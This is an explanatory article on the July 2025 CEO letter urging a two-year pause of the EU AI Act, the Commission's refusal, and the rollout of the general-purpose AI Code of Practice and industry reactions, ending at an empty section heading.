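# Henna Virkkunen's July 2025 response to CEO calls to pause the EU AI Act

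## What did the CEOs ask the Commission to pause, and why in July 2025?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations start to apply in stages over the following years. On 3 July 2025, thirty days before one of those stages, the heads of several dozen European companies published an open letter to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, asking it to propose postponing the Act's main obligations by two years. They addressed the letter to four people, including Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President who leads the Commission's digital policy. The Commission refused the next day.

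Much of the dispute was about timing. Companies had expected guidance on how to comply from a code of practice for AI models and a set of technical standards for AI systems, but both were late.

### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and leaves most systems alone. The letter concerned the rules in between, for general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

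A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

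A high-risk AI system is one intended for a sensitive purpose. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must set up risk management and human oversight, ensure the quality of the data, complete a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking.

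Article 113 of the AI Act sets the dates when its provisions start to apply. Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 113* reproduces the original wording, and the table shows it alongside the dates that a two-year pause would have produced.

| Obligations | Original application date | With two years added |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Already in application |
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
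| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029, if the pause covered them |

These application dates are when obligations become binding. For GPAI models, the power to punish a breach would come a year later. Article 113 applied the GPAI chapter from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which allows fines. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* explains that these fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and that Articles 88 to 93 give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI providers, its other enforcement powers. Those articles had no early date either, so they and Article 101 would apply from the general date of 2 August 2026.

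Models already on the market got more time to comply. In *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, a Euronews report on the letter, Kroet writes that Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, gave the enforcement deadlines as "2026 for new models and 2027 for existing models". If anything, this understated the concession, because under Article 111(3) a model that reached the market before 2 August 2025 did not have to comply at all until 2 August 2027. The Commission also treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a version released under a new name in late 2025 could still get the later date. The duties that began in August 2025 were therefore fairly narrow, since they applied to newly trained models and carried no fines for the first year. The CEOs' letter mentions neither the year without fines nor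 the longer period for existing models.

### The code and the standards

The Code of Practice is voluntary. GPAI providers can follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the Act, or they can demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Act requires, for instance, a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content. Without the Code, a company has to guess how much detail the AI Office will accept, and it may learn that it guessed wrong after the model is on sale.

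*Article 56* of the Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, which the Act's recitals say was meant to give providers three months to prepare. If no adequate Code existed by 2 August, the Commission could set common rules itself through implementing acts. The May deadline passed without a Code. Kroet (2025) reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that, according to an AI Office official, the Commission had received requests to keep the consultations open for longer. In a message quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Office similarly told participants that the delay was due to longer feedback cycles "as requested by all stakeholders" and a four-week consultation on accompanying guidelines. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* that another reason was the Commission's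 effort to secure the support of major AI companies while the US government applied pressure.

On either account, the Code was late partly because of efforts to accommodate those it would affect, including AI companies. That somewhat weakens the complaint when a model developer makes it, but it doesn't help a company that had asked for no extension and still had no Code. On the day of the letter, the Commission said that it would present the Code within days but that the Code might not apply until the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025). The Commission published the Code on 10 July.

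Harmonised standards do a similar job for high-risk systems. At the Commission's request, experts at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC turn broad legal duties into technical requirements that engineers can follow. The Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits its reference to the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the standard carries what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the rules it covers.

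The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a timeline in a Council of the EU document. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays". In a second request, the Commission called the subject technically complex and novel, and noted that the work now had to reflect the final text of the Act, which did not exist at the time of the first request. The new deadline was August 2026, the month the rules for Annex III systems were to apply, and the same timeline projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Even standards delivered on time would have come too late to be much use, because the Commission starts its own review only after the standards bodies finish.

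When Euronews asked about this in spring 2025, Regnier said that the standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them. He conceded that standards would make compliance "much easier" and said that the Commission might offer temporary alternatives, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. He was right that the standards were not legally required, but a manufacturer designing a product in 2025 for sale in late 2026 would have to settle its testing and documentation before it knew what the standard required, and perhaps do the work twice.

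Later events supported the companies on this point. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures" just to have the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which later amended the Act, names the late standards as one cause of "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The case for delaying the high-risk rules was therefore much stronger than the case for delaying the GPAI rules, although the GPAI deadline was more urgent.

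### The text of the letter

The letter, headed "Stop the Clock", is on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, the business coalition that organised it. It is addressed to Virkkunen, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Executive Vice-President Stéphane Séjourné and Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis. It first praises Europe for balancing regulation and innovation, then says that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" are upsetting that balance. According to the letter, this harms technology firms and every other industry that needs to deploy AI at scale.

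The signatories give no example of an overlap, name no provision of the Act they find unclear and offer no cost estimate. They say they have "developed detailed proposals", but the letter does not contain them.

The CEOs urged the Commission "to propose a two-year 'clock-stop'" before key obligations enter into force. The Act sets the dates for these obligations, and the Commission cannot suspend those dates on its own. It can propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU must then adopt. For the GPAI rules, that left thirty days, in July, for the Commission to make a proposal and for both institutions to agree on it.

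The CEOs asked the Commission to pause the GPAI obligations that applied from August 2025 and obligations "on e.g. high-risk AI systems" that applied from August 2026. The "e.g." leaves the full scope of the request unclear. The initiative's own summary, which Silicon Canals reported, also included the high-risk rules due in August 2027.

The signatories wanted the two years to allow for reasonable implementation by companies and "further simplification of the new rules". They tied simplification to the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission was already preparing, and to a wider "fitness check" of digital rules. They asked that both mark a "decisive pivot" towards more proportionate regulation. The letter therefore sought time to change the Act as well as to prepare for it. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on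 GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI*, read it as a plea for legal certainty from people who accept the need for regulation. His reading fits the letter's tone and its statement that AI must be subject to rules, but companies that wanted only certainty could get it from the Code and the standards without changes to the Act.

This also helps explain the timing. The GPAI date was a month away, and the Code had not yet been published. The omnibus was still in preparation, and EU ministers had debated a postponement in June. The letter welcomes "recent discussions" of a delay, so its signatories believed the EU was already somewhat open to one.

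### Who signed

The signatories included Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Philips and TotalEnergies, along with younger technology firms. Few of them had a direct stake in the GPAI rules as developers. Those that did most clearly were Mistral, a French maker of large language models, and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models. The Act affects aircraft and car manufacturers mainly as buyers of models and as makers or users of systems that may count as high-risk.

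General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the EU AI Champions Initiative. The initiative started with more than 60 companies at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and now claims over 110 supporting organisations. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg signed the letter on its behalf.

Press counts of the signatories differ, mostly because some reporters counted only companies and others counted every name. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 names: 46 companies, three associations and the initiative itself. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) cites 46 top executives, matching the number of companies, while Pinsent Masons counted all 50 names. SiliconANGLE (2025) took its figure of 44 companies from the Financial Times. That figure fits neither method and may come from an earlier version of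 the list. The list now online has 58 names: 52 companies, five associations and the initiative. The eight additions are Autone, Circus, CM.com, Freepik, Photoroom, TNG Technology Consulting, the Dutch Startup Association and ASD, the trade body for aerospace and defence.

Kroet's report on the letter names Siemens as a signatory, but the list of signatories instead includes Christian Bruch, chief executive of Siemens Energy, a separate company. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, had refused to sign a letter asking for postponement because he thought it did not go far enough. However, Techzine connects that letter with Google and Meta, and neither is on the list of 3 July.

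### Other appeals in the same weeks

American business had made similar demands earlier. On 6 June, Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, backed a Polish proposal to stop the clock. CCIA Europe is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Its *AI Act* (2025), issued on 26 June, asked EU heads of government, who were meeting in Brussels that day, to instruct the Commission to pause the Act. CCIA Europe didn't specify a number of years but wanted a postponement "until all missing elements are in place", a condition the Commission could in principle have met by finishing the documents.

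European founders and investors followed with their own letter, published on 30 June in Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it within days of Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson's call to freeze the rules. Nearly 30 people signed, including Anton Osika of the coding start-up Lovable and Steffen Tjerrild of the video company Synthesia. They too cited the missing Code and asked for a pause until the law was clear, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). The two campaigns overlapped slightly. Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* lists the Dutch mapping company TomTom among the firms behind the founders' letter, and TomTom's chief executive, Harold Goddijn, also signed the CEOs' letter.

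They did not entirely agree on which companies were being hurt. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new venture Elfcare, told Sifted that bigger companies "will probably be fine" because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and that the burden would fall on start-ups. Three days later, some of Europe's biggest companies asked for relief on behalf of both small and large firms.

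## What did Virkkunen and the Commission answer, and on what grounds?

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, said at a press briefing on Friday 4 July 2025 that there would be no pause because the law itself set the deadlines. Virkkunen had been less definite. In June she said the Commission might postpone parts of the Act if the supporting documents were late, and a few days before the briefing she promised a decision by the end of August. News reports of the refusal quote Regnier, and no public comment by Virkkunen that July on the CEOs' letter has come to light.

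### The ministers' meeting of 6 June

Telecommunications ministers discussed a pause in Luxembourg on 6 June. Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU at the time, had spent the spring asking trade associations and other governments what was wrong with EU digital law. It set out the answers in the Council's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), mostly as a long table of problems and remedies. One row proposes reusing the "stop-the-clock" mechanism from a recent package on sustainability rules to postpone technology laws "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The AI Act is one of the row's two examples.

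The Polish paper presents the mechanism as an idea from stakeholders, offered "for further analysis". But Poland's secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted it himself in the public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*.

Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, went furthest. He wanted a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, which is close to what the CEOs requested a month later. Heise's *AI Regulation* reported that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to extending the deadlines because the standards were late. Spain supported simplification but not deregulation. Its minister, Óscar López, said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," as quoted in Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

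Virkkunen told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Andrews dates the remark to 5 June, but the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2025) show that the transport ministers met that day and the telecoms ministers met on 6 June. Bertuzzi (2025) also reported on 6 June, in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, that Virkkunen had made the remark that day.

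She also criticized the debate itself. "This discussion has already created much uncertainty," she said, and it had made companies less willing to engage with the process. She had a point, since a company that thinks a rule may be delayed has a good reason to put off preparing for it. Her own remark gave companies another reason to wait. But the standards were visibly late, and few people would have believed a firm promise to keep every date.

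The ministers made no decision on the Polish paper, which was on the agenda under "any other business". The minutes record only that the Council "took note" of it. A Commission spokesperson later told Andrews that "all options remain open for consideration at this stage" on simplification. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told her that the Commission was "heavily divided", with different officials telling the press different things. Zenner was observing from Parliament and may have overstated the split, but the Commission's statements over the next four weeks fit his description.

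Members of the European Parliament also asked Virkkunen in June whether she would consider a temporary halt to enforcement. She didn't say yes or no, replying, "We are currently implementing the AI Act," and adding that she wanted to do so in an innovation-friendly way, according to Reuters' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* (2025).

### The promise of a decision by the end of August

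On Monday 30 June, Virkkunen said one of the two missing documents would be published before the August date: "We will publish the code of practice before that" (SiliconANGLE, *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act*, 2025). In an interview with Politico that week, she said the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay parts of the Act.

Reports of the interview give different conditions for the decision. Pinsent Masons wrote that it concerned the high-risk rules and would depend on whether the standards were finished. RCR Wireless mentioned standards and guidelines. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* said Virkkunen would consider a delay only if the Code was not ready.

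Pinsent Masons' version is the most likely. Virkkunen had just promised the Code within weeks, so there was little reason to make an end-of-August decision depend on it. The decision was still pending in early August, after the Code had come out, and *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described it as a decision about the high-risk requirements due in August 2026.

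According to a journalist who raised the interview at the 4 July briefing, Virkkunen had also said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. She said much the same in November at a technology conference in Lisbon, telling Euronews that the standards "need to be ready one year before the next phase" (*EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, 2025).

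She probably chose the end of August because of the one-year condition. The first high-risk rules were due in August 2026, so the standards had to exist by about August 2025 to give companies a year with them. The standards bodies did not expect to deliver until the second half of 2026, so the year would end in the second half of 2027. By her own test, the August 2026 date was already unworkable when she gave the interview.

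She may not have known this. The same journalist said she had told Politico that the standards would be ready in August, which he pointed out was wrong by about a year. The standards bodies had earlier been aiming for August 2025, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith, so she may have been using an old timetable.

### The statements of 3 and 4 July

On the day the CEOs published their letter, the Commission commented mainly on the Code. A spokesperson said that the European AI Board, where member states' representatives coordinate on the Act, was discussing when to implement the Code, "with the end of 2025 being considered". The same spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's commitment to the goals of the Act "remains unchanged" (*Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules*, 2025). Kroet reports that Regnier gave Euronews a nearly identical line.

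Some reporters took this to mean that the Code would not appear until December. *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (Mukherjee, 2025) described a plan to publish the guidance by the end of the year, and *European Commission Says It Won’t Delay Implementation of AI Act* (PYMNTS, 2025) said its release might be delayed until then. But the Commission was still promising to publish the Code within days, and the timing it was prepared to discuss was how soon signatories would have to start following it. A spokesperson confirmed to Mukherjee that the legal obligations for GPAI models would begin on 2 August either way.

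The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked Regnier when the Commission would say yes or no to the calls for delay from businesses and "a few member countries". According to the transcript in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he replied, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period ..."

Regnier's reason was that "we have legal deadlines established in the legal text". He listed the dates for the prohibitions, the GPAI obligations and the high-risk obligations. The European Parliament and the Council had adopted that text, and the Commission's job was to enforce it. He said of the deadlines that "there's very little we can do about it".

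He then turned to what the Commission could do within those limits:

- It would present the Code in the coming days, and the date from which signatories had to follow it was open to discussion.
- An AI service desk would help companies comply. Regnier told the briefing that the Commission had already established it, but IAPP (2025), citing his LinkedIn post of the same day, reported that the Commission was still setting it up.
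- Companies that found the administrative burden too heavy could raise this in connection with the simplification omnibus, due later in the year.

The flexibility on the Code was of limited value because it did not postpone the legal duties. Asked what implementing the Code meant in practice, Regnier said that the date by which signatories would commit to it "can be discussed". A company that signed in August and began to follow the Code in December would still have had to meet the legal duties for any new model it released in between, but without the Code's measures in place to show compliance. The practical risk was small, because the AI Office could not fine anyone before August 2026.

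Regnier's phrase "no grace period" wasn't quite accurate, because the Act already had grace periods for providers of general-purpose AI. He was ruling out any further concession.

The journalist who had read the Politico interview then told Regnier that Virkkunen's claim in it about the standards was incorrect. He asked whether her other two claims still held, that the Commission would decide on a pause in August and that companies would get a year after the standards were final. Regnier answered that he would "of course confirm" what she had said, but only "in the sense that" she was in touch with industry and listening to its concerns. He said that the Commission did not write the standards and that "they will be ready when they will be ready".

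The journalist asked again whether a decision would come the next month. Regnier replied that if Virkkunen said "they will be ready next month, we'll take it from there", which seems to refer to the standards rather than the decision. He had ruled out a pause a few minutes earlier, but he did not retract Virkkunen's promise to decide whether to have one.

Press coverage suggested that the Commission had not ruled out every form of delay. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* limited the refusal in its headline to a "generalised" grace period "at this stage". IAPP's report on the briefing cites another Commission spokesperson, who told Euractiv that all options remained open with the omnibus.

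### Who can postpone the AI Act

Regnier was right that the Commission could not change the dates on its own. The Commission also could not properly tell companies to ignore a deadline that was still in force, because the EU treaties make it responsible for ensuring that EU law is applied.

But the CEOs had urged the Commission "to propose" a postponement, not to suspend the Act itself, and it had the power to make such a proposal. With few exceptions, Parliament and the Council can adopt a law only if the Commission has proposed it. Either can request a proposal, but the Commission can decline if it gives reasons. When Czechia and Poland argued for a delay in June, they were therefore addressing the one institution that could start the process. "We have legal deadlines" explains why the Commission could not grant a delay itself, but not why it would not propose one.

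Changing a date in the AI Act takes exactly the same kind of proposal as the amendments planned for the omnibus that Regnier mentioned. If the Commission was free to suggest lighter duties in the autumn, it was almost certainly free to suggest later dates too.

Regnier could have answered the CEOs more directly by defending the dates on their merits, as others did. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable but that a long one would deprive the Act "of the momentum it needs to work". Zenner said Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Zenner still wanted regulators to do their best with them, because he thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first opposition.

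The Commission also had a less formal option: keep the dates but be lenient with companies at first. Eduardo Ustaran, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, gave Andrews the example of the two "Schrems" judgments, in which the EU's top court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. He said data protection authorities did not pursue companies the next day, but showed "a degree of tolerance" while they adapted. The Act in effect already did this for GPAI models by providing a year without fines. Leniency would have been harder to arrange for high-risk systems, because national authorities do most of the enforcement and the Commission cannot make promises on their behalf.

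### Whether a proposal could have come in time

The EU could not have delayed the GPAI rules in time. The letter came only thirty days before they applied, and EU law normally gives national parliaments eight weeks to examine a draft before the Council can adopt it, though there is an exception for urgent cases. Parliament's last plenary session before the summer break began on 7 July, four days after the letter. MEPs were also due to vote at that session on a motion of no confidence in Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, and Roccia (2025), in *A view from Brussels*, expected her negotiations with Parliament to be "very challenging at times".

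The precedent cited in the Polish paper shows how fast the EU can act. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed postponing several corporate sustainability duties. Parliament fast-tracked the proposal and voted for it on 3 April, and the Council approved it on 14 April. The resulting Directive (EU) 2025/794 gave many companies two more years before their first sustainability reports and delayed by one year the first duties to check supply chains for abuses. The Commission had put the new dates in a short, separate proposal and the disputed changes of substance in another, so that the delay could be adopted without waiting for agreement on the substance.

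The whole process took 47 days. At that speed, even without a summer break, a proposal made on the day of the CEOs' letter would have become law around 19 August, more than two weeks after the GPAI rules began to apply. The two institutions could in theory have postponed rules that already applied, but companies would then have faced obligations that lapsed after a few weeks. To stop the GPAI rules from applying at all, the CEOs needed a proposal by early June at the latest, around the time the ministers were discussing the idea in Luxembourg.

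The precedent is also weaker for GPAI models because the Polish paper proposed postponing a law when the tools for complying with it were missing, and the main tool for GPAI providers arrived on 10 July. It came late and left companies little more than three weeks to study it, which is a fair argument for leniency in the first months but a weak one for a two-year pause.

None of this applied to the high-risk rules. The first of them were thirteen months away, the standards would not be ready, and the EU had just shown that it could postpone a law in seven weeks, so even a slow amendment would have been in time. The Commission eventually proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That took a little over seven months, even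 though the text changed more than dates. At the same pace, a proposal in early July 2025 would have become law in February 2026, and companies would have known their new deadline almost six months before the old one.

The Commission had a reason to wait before deciding whether to delay the high-risk rules. It was consulting on them until 18 July and, according to Pinsent Masons, was considering changes to how the Act classifies high-risk systems and to the duties attached to them. On 4 July it could have explained this, rejected a delay for GPAI models and confirmed that it would decide on high-risk systems later. Virkkunen took roughly that position in the Politico interview. Regnier instead listed August 2025 and August 2026 together as legal deadlines and gave one answer for both.

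## What happened when the August 2025 deadline arrived, and how did industry react?

The rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, the date set in the Act. In the weeks before, the Commission published the Code of Practice and two other documents that companies had been waiting for. It also promised a lenient first year to any company that signed the Code. Most of the leading American and European developers signed, but Meta refused.

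### What the Commission published

| Date | What the Commission delivered | Days before the rules applied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Code of Practice | 23 |
| 18 July | Guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover | 15 |
| 24 July | Template for the summary of training content | 9 |
| 1 August | Finding, with the AI Board, that the Code is adequate | 1 |

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers and correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

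Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes what signatories commit to. Under the transparency chapter, they fill in a standard form about each model, and regulators must request the information intended for them and state a legal basis. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Under the copyright chapter, companies promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data and to keep their web crawlers off known piracy sites. Under the safety chapter, developers should estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tiers, explain how they decide which risks are acceptable, and describe their security measures.

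In return, the Commission mainly checks whether signatories are following the Code. In its answers to questions about signing, the European Commission (2025) said that it expects companies that don't sign to show how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. These companies may also get more requests for information and for access to their models.

Virkkunen invited all providers to sign the Code. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said. Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the negotiations on the Act, thought it was too closely aligned with those needs. They complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that cut public transparency and weakened the risk provisions. They said it had not consulted Parliament on the changes, although most providers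 had reportedly seen the full final draft.

The guidelines followed on 18 July. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text (EU Reporter, *Commission publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). That threshold is a hundredth of the one at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The guidelines also define "provider" and explain which open-source models are exempt. Virkkunen said they would help companies, "from start-ups to major developers, to innovate with confidence".

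The Commission's guidelines mattered most to companies that adapt other developers' models. The MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi pointed out in an interview, *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), that only a few companies build frontier models, but thousands could be fine-tuning them (training an existing model further for their own purposes). Under the law, enough fine-tuning can create a new model and make the company its provider. Until 18 July, these companies did not know how much fine-tuning the Commission would consider enough.

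The third document, the template, settled how much detail providers must publish about their training data. The Commission published it on 24 July, as it told the French Senate in a letter the following month. Bertuzzi had suspected that the Commission would hold it back until mid-August, when much of Europe is on holiday, because AI companies or copyright holders might attack it.

On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that companies could use the Code to show compliance, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before that day, when the Code did not yet have official standing.

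Public authorities were not ready either. The Act gave member states until 2 August to appoint the bodies that would supervise AI systems. Kroet's *Is Europe ready to police AI?* cites an expert at the Centre for Democracy and Technology who said many would miss the date. Bertuzzi said almost none had finished, and the Commission was still looking for a lead scientist and a manager for its AI safety unit.

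### The grace period for signatories

On 4 July Regnier said there was "no grace period". Bertuzzi (2025) said in *What a grace period for AI companies means under the EU code* that by 22 July the Commission had "at last confirmed" one for companies that signed the Code. He told Jahangir that officials had first offered it to developers in private meetings and acknowledged it only after the press found out.

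For the first year only, the AI Office will assume that signatories who do not carry out every commitment immediately are acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's general questions and answers on the Code. It will work with them towards full compliance rather than treat them as having broken the Code, and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act".

The answers about signing are more guarded. The AI Office will "not necessarily" consider that a late signatory has broken its commitments, and the assurance about the Act itself is missing. A company deciding how fast to spend on compliance would have reason to prefer the version with that assurance, but could not be sure that the Commission would stand by it.

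The Act had not been amended and its dates had not moved, but signatories got something close to a grace period. In exchange for agreeing to follow the Code, they got some of the time the CEOs had asked for.

In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that the promise's value lay in what would happen after the first year, which carried no fines. The Commission could spend that year collecting information about companies that had not signed, then open full investigations as soon as its powers began. Its early requests would have no legal force, but a company that ignored them would start on bad terms with its regulator. Bertuzzi doubted that the Commission would follow through, because it had enforced other digital laws mildly. The US administration nevertheless accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi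 reported.

The good-faith promise also cleared up confusion about what Commission spokespeople meant on 3 and 4 July when they mentioned "implementing" the Code at the end of 2025. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) took this to mean that signatories would have time to put the measures in place while the AI Office assumed good faith. The Commission offers much the same in its answers but does not mention the end of 2025.

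### Who signed, and who did not

The first list of signatories had 26 companies. A 4 August copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, as well as Europe's Mistral and Aleph Alpha. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Support was a little narrower than the total suggests. By September 2026, eight of the original signatories, including Lawise and Re-AuditIA, were no longer listed and three others had joined, leaving 21. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the Commission's page gives no reason for the changes. All the large developers that had signed in full remained on the list.

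Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the AI Code of Practice. Bertuzzi had expected the Commission to allow partial signatures only as a last resort, because the copyright chapter would mean nothing if every major developer skipped it. The Commission allowed one within days of his interview, and xAI is the only partial signatory listed. xAI must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Stieffatre reports in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* that xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said the chapters it had rejected were harmful to innovation.

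Several companies signed despite similar complaints. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Aleph Alpha, a German company that had contributed to the drafting, was much more positive. Its *A Signature and a Stance* welcomed lighter obligations for smaller providers and "dialogue-based enforcement", a phrase that fairly describes the first year.

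Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the EU's AI Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The French law firm UGGC Avocats later noted that he also cited the European CEOs' letter in support.

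MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported that the Commission had by then said companies could opt out of individual chapters. Meta could therefore have signed just one chapter, as xAI did, and chose to sign none. It still had to comply with the Act, but it gave up the simpler way of proving compliance and the good-faith treatment.

Two companies supported both the pause and the Code. Mistral, whose chief executive Arthur Mensch had signed the CEOs' letter on 3 July, announced within ten days that it would sign the Code. Black Forest Labs was not on the 4 August list of signatories, but the European Commission's page included it by April 2026. Neither company seems to have explained publicly why it supported both. The two positions don't conflict, since a company can want a later deadline and still take the easiest route to meeting the current one. Caroli and Uuk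 criticised Mensch's support for a pause because he had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

None of the other companies that signed the CEOs' letter appear on either version of the list, which is unsurprising because few of them develop GPAI models.

### What industry still objected to

Complaints about the GPAI rules shifted from the Code's absence to its contents. On the day the Code was published, CCIA Europe called it a "disproportionate burden". It objected to external evaluations of models in the safety chapter, and to complaint handling and special requirements for search engines in the copyright chapter. It argued that companies that signed would be worse off than those that didn't. Amazon and Google, both CCIA Europe members, still signed the Code.

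CCIA Europe also said that companies needed more time because the guidelines were still missing. This complaint was reasonable on 10 July, and the Commission partly addressed it eight days later. Other software groups were milder. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed better protection of trade secrets but wanted a more flexible timetable for the Code's commitments, according to Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. The Information Technology Industry Council told Andrews that the guidelines should allow sufficient time for compliance. For companies willing to sign, the lenient first year largely met these requests.

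Nothing comparable happened for high-risk systems, whose standards were still missing. In early August, Bertuzzi described companies as being in "regulatory limbo" over a possible delay, with no decision expected before September. He had told Jahangir that a good standard normally takes up to four years, while the Act allowed two. He thought a pause of about one year was most likely, but warned that the standards might be no closer after it, because companies and other groups with conflicting interests need a deadline to reach agreement.

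Trade bodies kept pressing for a delay. In the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published later by the European Round Table for Industry, they asked the EU to adopt one as quickly as it had for the sustainability rules.

The heads of Siemens and SAP instead called for a revision of the rules themselves, in a July interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung reported by Techzine. Siemens chief Roland Busch blamed the AI Act for much of Europe's lag and called the Data Act, the EU law on access to and sharing of data, "toxic" for digital business models. SAP's Christian Klein warned against copying the American focus on infrastructure. Both men wanted Europe to reform its data rules before investing in data centres.

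Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who leads the trade association DigitalEurope, was also worried about the Data Act. Roccia reported that she called a one-year delay to its September 2025 obligations "essential". Neither postponing the AI Act nor improving the Code would have addressed these complaints.

### The case against a delay

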